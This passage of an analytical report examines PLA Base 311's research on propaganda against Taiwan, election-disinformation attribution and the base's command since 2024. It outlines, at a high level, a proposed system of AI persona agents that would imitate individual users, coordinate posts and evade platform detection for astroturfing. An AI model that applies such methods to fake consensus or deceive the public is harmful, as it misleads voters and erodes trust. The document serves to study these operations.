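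Some of the unit's technical work would be useful to propagandists. In 2015 Hu, Zhou Jingcai and Yue Hong published the design of a full-text search system, which Charon and Jeangène Vilmer describe as a way to find relevant content in very large amounts of data. A 2010 paper dealt with how to schedule large-scale messaging over a network. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer cite it only to identify members of the unit. Its subject is closer to propaganda than that of most other papers on their list, though a bank or a spammer could also use the work.

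Yue Hong, an engineer with a doctorate, links the two kinds of work most directly. In December 2015 Yue and two colleagues published a method that uses a neural network to detect "zombie fans", the fake followers that make a microblog account look popular. Four months earlier, the same name in the same characters (岳虹) had appeared on the article about the Taipei election. The link depends on the name, but both authors belonged to the base, so they were probably the same person. Anyone who can detect fake followers also knows what gives them away. But the paper is about detection, which a propaganda office also needs in order to know how many of its readers are real.

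### Li Bicheng's model

Hu also co-authored the June 2019 paper, and is presumably the researcher from Base 311 whom Marcellino and colleagues mention without naming. The lead author, Li Bicheng, spent his career at PLA research institutions before becoming a professor at Huaqiao University, a civilian university in Fujian. He no longer claims a PLA affiliation, but he still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding. In 2016 he published a design for a system of "online public opinion struggle" and called for better "online information deception".

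The PLA's automated posts did not reflect a supposed author's personality, occupation or age, so platforms easily identified and deleted them. To solve this problem, Li, Hu and Xiong proposed software agents that would each behave like a particular person.

In their outline, a command centre sends the system orders and an assessment of current opinion. The system picks a text-generation model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and writes posts that fit a given character. It adjusts its timing and methods as opinion changes, then publishes the posts while imitating that character's online habits. Finally, it coordinates several agents so that they support one another. This would be astroturfing, the faking of a popular consensus, with software replacing most of the people involved.

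In 2019 the text generation was the weak point. Li was still working on it in January 2023, when he and a colleague published a way to make the emotion in generated text more convincing, using a modified version of BERT, an early Google language model. Marcellino and colleagues point out that generative AI has since solved the problem Li described, because it can cheaply produce large amounts of text in the voices of many different people. It would also help avoid a mistake in earlier Chinese posts aimed at Taiwan, which were recognizable because they used the mainland's simplified characters.

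No public evidence shows that anyone deployed Li's system. RAND's 183-page study of him, *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying* (Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues), has sections on how the system would work and how Li tested it. According to NTD's *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* (2024), the study describes a simulated test environment and concludes that China could probably put the system into operation. The Washington Times (2024) made the stronger claim that Li is leading the Chinese military into adopting AI. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga had testified eight months earlier that there was "no direct evidence" that the PLA was using generative AI for online influence. He also noted that SSF researchers had published little on the subject.

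The best sign that the SSF acquired software of this general kind is a sales presentation by GoLaxy, a Chinese data firm, now hosted on a Vanderbilt University website. In it, the company said that state bodies including "front-line units" of the SSF were using parts of its GoPro system for guiding opinion. It said the system drew on eight million sources to follow events in Taiwan, Hong Kong and other places. For two events, one of them a planned visit to Taiwan by the American politician Mike Pompeo, GoLaxy claimed to have monitored 9.66 million Twitter users and identified more than 3,000 main participants and over 100 opinion leaders. It offered to help clients answer them quickly.

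GoLaxy had a product to sell, and it is unclear whether Base 311 was one of those "front-line units". But the company has long worked in the field. Ohlberg (2026) found in *Outsourcing Influence* that it was marketing a system for monitoring public opinion to government and corporate clients as early as 2009.

Many PLA writers outside the base have wanted automated propaganda. Marcellino and colleagues found calls dating back to 2005 for "synthetic information", meaning fake content built partly from genuine material. In 2022, two PLA writers urged the army to "have the courage to use social bots" for "information bombing" of an enemy's networks. In 2023, Chen Changxiao, Li Hao and two co-authors wrote that better deepfakes would make offensive operations "more covert". Chen and Li seem to be the same men who wrote the 2024 history of CDO.

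Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, was more cautious, warning in 2023 against overestimating generative AI. The party's censorship may be another obstacle, since even covert Chinese posts tend to keep to approved talking points, even when these do little to persuade foreigners. Interest in AI has continued across the PLA. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals and identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals.

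### From writings to operations

The inference that the base acted on these ideas deserves to be taken seriously. In seven years, the staff of the PLA's only known psychological warfare unit went from describing Taiwanese microblogs to explaining how to infiltrate Facebook groups and listing the equipment they lacked. The unit employed engineers who understood fake followers and a chief engineer who later helped design automated ones. The October 2018 article came out a month before Taiwan's local elections, and Taiwanese officials blamed the SSF for online interference in those elections. At least some of this work was probably connected to what the unit did.

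Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun nevertheless concluded only that the PLA, and especially Base 311, prepared for and "may have executed" a campaign against the 2018 elections. Two years later, Marcellino and colleagues wrote that the base's 2018 research "very likely supported" such efforts. They cite only the 2021 article for this, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga had co-written, so the stronger wording does not reflect new evidence.

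The dates also limit the equipment article's value as evidence. Liu and colleagues were asking for research in October 2018, too late for any results to be used in November, and their complaints suggest that the base had few automated tools at the time. Weng and Chen's method needed only patient people with convincing accounts. If the base did run a campaign that autumn, it probably did most of the work by hand.

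## Where the assessments are uncertain: attribution, effect and command since 2024

### The 2018 elections and the figure of 300,000

Taiwanese officials blamed the PLA for interference in the 2018 local elections before the vote. On 1 November the head of the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, told legislators that Beijing and the PLA were behind a campaign of fake news. Two days later an anonymous source in the bureau gave details, which the Taipei Times (2018) published.

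According to the bureau's source, Chinese outlets such as the Global Times usually published a story first. Then either the PLA's cyberwarfare division or the "50 Cent Army", people Beijing pays to post in its favour, reworked it for platforms used in Taiwan, such as LINE and PTT, the island's largest bulletin board. The source therefore left open whether soldiers or civilians did the posting. The article does not mention Base 311.

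The source traced the effort to a PLA unit founded at the end of 2015, evidently the SSF, and said the branch had an estimated 300,000 personnel. Other outlets soon turned this estimate for a whole military branch into a more alarming figure for the size of an election team. MCLC's *Taiwan accuses China of election meddling*, an article sent to a mailing list on China, quotes the Liberty Times as saying that the PLA had about 300,000 "cyber-savvy soldiers". Radio Free Asia reported in *Democratic Taiwan Battling Disinformation From China Ahead of Elections* that China had mobilised some 300,000 cyber operatives against the island's internet users.

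The 2018 estimate looks too high even for the SSF as a whole. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm 2024) suggests that the SSF had between 200,000 and 250,000 people, including those who launched rockets, tracked satellites and ran the PLA's communications networks. The 2018 estimate is 20 to 50 per cent higher. Base 311 and its six regiments can only have been a small part of the total, so the estimate is almost no help in working out how many people were trying to influence Taiwanese voters.

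Dahm also thinks Western analysts have probably overstated the SSF's leading role in psychological operations. He found very little evidence that it controlled such operations against the United States or other countries. Taiwan is the exception because of Base 311.

On 10 December, after the vote, a bureau official said there was no evidence that China had meddled in the elections, although Beijing often spread fake news in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan. This is hard to reconcile with the statements of early November, but the official may have meant only that the bureau could not prove a particular operation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun add that the government and the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) avoided linking disinformation directly to the party's losses, probably because Taiwanese politics is so partisan.

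They also noted in 2021 that Taiwan had published nothing like the declassified American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. A parliamentary committee's May 2019 report dealt mostly with countermeasures. Outsiders therefore have the bureau's conclusions without the intelligence behind them.

The case for the base's involvement relies on its mission, its staff's writings and some suggestive parallels. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun mention reports that people in China ran Facebook groups supporting Han Kuo-yu, the opposition Kuomintang's surprise winner in Kaohsiung in 2018. They see the groups as applying lessons that the base's researchers had drawn from Ko Wen-je's campaign in Taipei. That is plausible, but by 2018 it was widely known that Facebook groups could help a candidate, so the people running them need not have learned this from the base's research.

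One of the bureau source's examples shows how easily attribution can go wrong. The source blamed Chinese specialists for exploiting a false story that Chinese consular officials had helped passengers stranded at Osaka's Kansai airport after a typhoon. Taiwan's representative in Osaka killed himself after false reports that he had not done enough for Taiwanese travellers. In 2019 Taipei prosecutors charged a prominent DPP member they accused of spreading those reports, according to Reuters' *Chinese 'rumors' and 'cyber armies'*. Foreign Policy's *Taiwan's War on Fake News Is Hitting the Wrong Targets* used the case to argue that Taipei had begun to see Beijing behind every online rumour.

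The charge means that a divisive rumour, even one that suits Beijing, is poor evidence of who spread it. China could still be involved, since a story can start on one side of the strait and people on the other can choose to use it.

Better evidence would have to identify specific people or machines. American authorities named individuals in another part of the PLA in February 2020, when they indicted members of a military research unit over the theft of the Equifax records. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello 2025) connects those men to an office with a known unit number and address. No comparable indictment or declassified assessment has tied Base 311 to the 2018 accounts.

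### Other Chinese bodies do the same work

In January 2026 the National Security Bureau published an analysis of China's "cognitive warfare" against Taiwan during 2025. The bureau counted 45,590 fake accounts, up from 28,216 the year before, and more than 2.3 million pieces of disinformation. The division of labour below combines details from the Taipei Times (2026), Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026) and Fang's *China Employs 'Government-Civilian Partnership' in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says* (2026).

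| Task | Chinese bodies that the bureau holds responsible | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data on Taiwanese politicians and opinion leaders | Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of State Security, Political Work Department of the Central Military Commission | GoLaxy, Meiya Pico |
| Running fake news websites | Central Publicity Department, Ministry of Public Security | Haixunshe, Haimai, Huya |
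| Managing automated accounts | Cyberspace Administration, United Front Work Department, PLA Cyberspace Force | Technology companies |
| Running content farms through Facebook pages | "Beijing" | Wubianjie Group |

The three articles differ on the third row of the table. Focus Taiwan attributes the automated accounts to the Publicity Department and the Ministry of Public Security, while the Taipei Times and Fang name the three bodies listed there. In both versions, the bureau blames seven party, state and military organisations, and none of the articles mentions Base 311.

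Base 311 may still have been active despite its absence from the list. The bureau may have included the base's work under the Cyberspace Force, the most likely successor to the SSF as its parent, or left the unit out to protect sources. But the list makes it harder to argue that an operation must be Base 311's because nobody else in China does this work. The data firm GoLaxy, which had advertised its work for the SSF, appears on the list as a contractor for two civilian bodies and the army's political department.

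Two other investigations from 2025 and 2026 did not lead to Base 311. Radio Free Asia's investigation of a talk show led to Fujian's Straits TV, a provincial state channel, and Reuters's April 2026 investigation with the research group IORG concerned official party media. Lingua Sinica's *Chinese Propaganda Floods Taiwanese Social Media* reports an earlier IORG finding that output of anti-democracy content doubled in the first half of 2025. IORG sorted this content into 22 narratives, which researchers can use to track what the party wants Taiwanese people to believe, but not to identify which office wrote a given post.

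Before the local elections of 28 November 2026, the bureau reported another rise in disputed or false items. It counted more than 2.5 million in the first nine months of the year, about 48 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The sequence it described had hardly changed since 2018. Official media often created a story, which "online troll armies" and public relations firms then amplified. Officials also flagged nearly 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts to Meta, the platform's owner, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026).

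Three Taiwanese civil groups published their own findings on 4 December, reporting that some people had posed as Taiwanese citizens and that some Facebook pages had attracted readers with pets and travel before turning to politics. According to Radio Free Asia's *AI假账号、政治迷因、广告投放 中国介入台湾地方选举多管齐下* (2026), account-management data and advertising payment records pointed to China in some cases. Such data are firmer evidence than the opinions in a post, but they identify a country rather than a military unit.

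The pet and travel pages resemble a method that two Base 311 researchers recommended in 2018, which was to build trust in Facebook groups before introducing politics. The bureau describes the same method in the content farms of Wubianjie, a marketing company. Anyone who wants to build an audience before showing it propaganda could arrive at this method independently, so its use does not identify the base as the operator.

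### Beijing's response

Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation, and it rejected the accusations again in 2026 (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*). It also accuses Taiwan of similar conduct. On 21 January 2026, when asked about a Taiwanese report on Chinese hacking, Taiwan Affairs Office spokesman Peng Qing'en accused the DPP authorities of fabricating rumours to smear the mainland. In its headline, given in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*, the office said the DPP repeatedly directs military intelligence agencies and online trolls to carry out cyberattacks against the mainland.

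The party's fear of hostile information is much older than this exchange. In a Japanese air force research note, 大磯 光範 (2025) argues that the party has guarded against Western information and infiltration since 1949. The note treats "peaceful evolution" and "colour revolutions", the party's terms for attempts to undermine communist rule from within, as part of what is now called cognitive warfare. It describes Taiwan's internal politics as the main battlefield. Base 311's engineers also saw themselves as defenders, at least in part, since one of them lectured in 2009 on Taiwanese psychological warfare online.

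Taiwan may well run its own operations, but that would not make the accusations against China false. Beijing's general denial is hard to believe because PLA regulations provide for psychological warfare and Chinese military websites have praised a unit for waging it against Taiwan. The denial could still be true of a particular account or rumour, and Taiwan's government has its own reasons to blame Beijing.

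### Whether the work changes opinion

Charon and Jeangène Vilmer concluded in 2021 that China's more aggressive influence operations had brought tactical successes but were a strategic failure, because they had badly damaged the country's image. This conclusion covers Chinese operations worldwide, so it applies only indirectly to Base 311. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* (Gershaneck, 2026) is more alarmed and says the party seeks "cognitive dominance—mind control". There is little evidence that China has come close to achieving this in Taiwan.

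Election results are a poor test of effect. Han Kuo-yu won Kaohsiung in 2018, then lost the 2020 presidential election with 38.6 per cent of the vote to Tsai Ing-wen's 57.1 per cent. In November 2026, after the bureau had reported its 48 per cent rise in disinformation, the DPP went from controlling five of the 22 cities and counties to controlling ten, and its share of the vote rose by 6.5 percentage points. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) warns against treating the vote as a referendum on relations with China, because local issues decided most races.

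The DPP might have done even better without the hostile posts, or the posts might have annoyed people into supporting it. The totals are consistent with either possibility, but they do show that a large increase in output does not always lead to a visible defeat for the party it attacks.

Figures for reach are only slightly more informative. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found that posts from 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts had drawn more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That is more than one view per person in Taiwan, but one person can account for many views, and a view may mean only that somebody scrolled past.

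Experts interviewed for *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) said that disinformation can erode trust in the democratic system even when it does not directly influence voters. Once people expect fake accounts, they can dismiss real opponents as fake. Taiwanese politicians can add to the distrust. In October 2026, one insinuated that online posters supporting Puma Shen, a disinformation scholar and the DPP's candidate for Taipei mayor, were paid propaganda.

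Neither the election results nor the view counts measure a change in anyone's opinion. Decades of Chinese propaganda may have made people in the base's audience wary or worn some of them down. Psychological warfare is also supposed to make people doubt, during a blockade or invasion, that resistance is worthwhile, and a local election in peacetime cannot show whether it would.

A useful test would compare Taiwanese people who had seen known Chinese posts with similar people who had not, and follow both groups for months. Platforms could help by revealing who saw posts from the accounts they removed. Researchers could not fully assess the effect of Base 311 in particular until they knew which posts came from the base.

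### Who commands the base now

On 19 April 2024 the PLA abolished the SSF. Its space and cyber departments became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and its communications organisation became the Information Support Force. All three now answer directly to the Central Military Commission. Dahm reports that Base 311 had moved to the SSF's cyber department, so the simplest inference is that the base then became part of the Cyberspace Force.

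The PLA did not explain why it dissolved the Strategic Support Force (SSF). Costello and McReynolds thought the SSF might have been a temporary home for new forces, and that corruption might have hastened its end. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, finds neither argument convincing. He thinks the SSF had become an unnecessary layer of management, because its space and cyber forces kept doing the same work in the same places with little coordination from above.

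If he is right, the end of the SSF may have changed little in Fuzhou. His view would also weaken the argument that joining the SSF had made the base more dangerous. Analysts had expected hackers to supply propagandists with stolen data, but a headquarters that struggled to coordinate its main branches may have done little for a specialised unit opposite Taiwan.

Costello gives the most detailed account of what came next. The Cyberspace Force has five regional bases for technical reconnaissance, or electronic spying, and a sixth organisation, the Cyberspace Operations Base. That base, Unit 32087 in Beijing, handles cyber attack, electronic warfare, psychological warfare and research for the whole country. His source for these duties dates from December 2020, so the arrangement seems to have existed before the Cyberspace Force became independent.

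The Cyberspace Operations Base could command Base 311, because it holds corps leader grade, one step above the grade that analysts gave Base 311. But Costello does not mention Base 311 in his article, and he names units for cyber attack, electronic warfare and research but none for psychological warfare. He says the new organisation drew its units from two former General Staff departments, the navy, the air force, the Rocket Force and the military regions. He does not list the General Political Department, which Base 311 came from.

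The base could instead report directly to the Cyberspace Force's headquarters, or have returned to the political side of the PLA, under the Political Work Department. The National Security Bureau's report of January 2026 describes both organisations as trying to influence Taiwanese opinion, so it does not help establish which one the base reports to. The Cyberspace Force remains the better guess because nobody has produced evidence that the base has left it.

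Costello now finds that the SSF had few new unit numbers to assign and preferred to let units keep their old ones, so the base's continued use of 61716 in 2021 need not mean that its position was provisional. The base can also be confused with Unit 61726, a former signals intelligence bureau in Wuhan.

A lack of mentions in the Chinese military press also proves little. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025) found that no PLA articles that year had used five-digit cover numbers, unlike articles in earlier years. A search of that year's articles for 61716 would therefore find nothing even if the unit had not changed.

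American official statements are similarly broad. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026) quotes the US Department of War as saying that Beijing "almost certainly considers cognitive domain operations to be a key component" of its pressure on Taiwan. The quoted statement does not specify who commands these operations. Open sources do not establish which headquarters has given Base 311 its orders since April 2024, or whether the base still uses its old number.

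Routine documents could show who has commanded Base 311 since 2024. A tender that paired 77 Meizhu Street with a new parent organisation would be strong evidence, as would a journal article whose author listed both the base and the Cyberspace Force as affiliations. Recruitment notices for civilian staff could also help. Costello used them to locate several of the new bases, but a 2024 recruitment plan listed units under six-digit codes, which outsiders must first match to the unit numbers they know.
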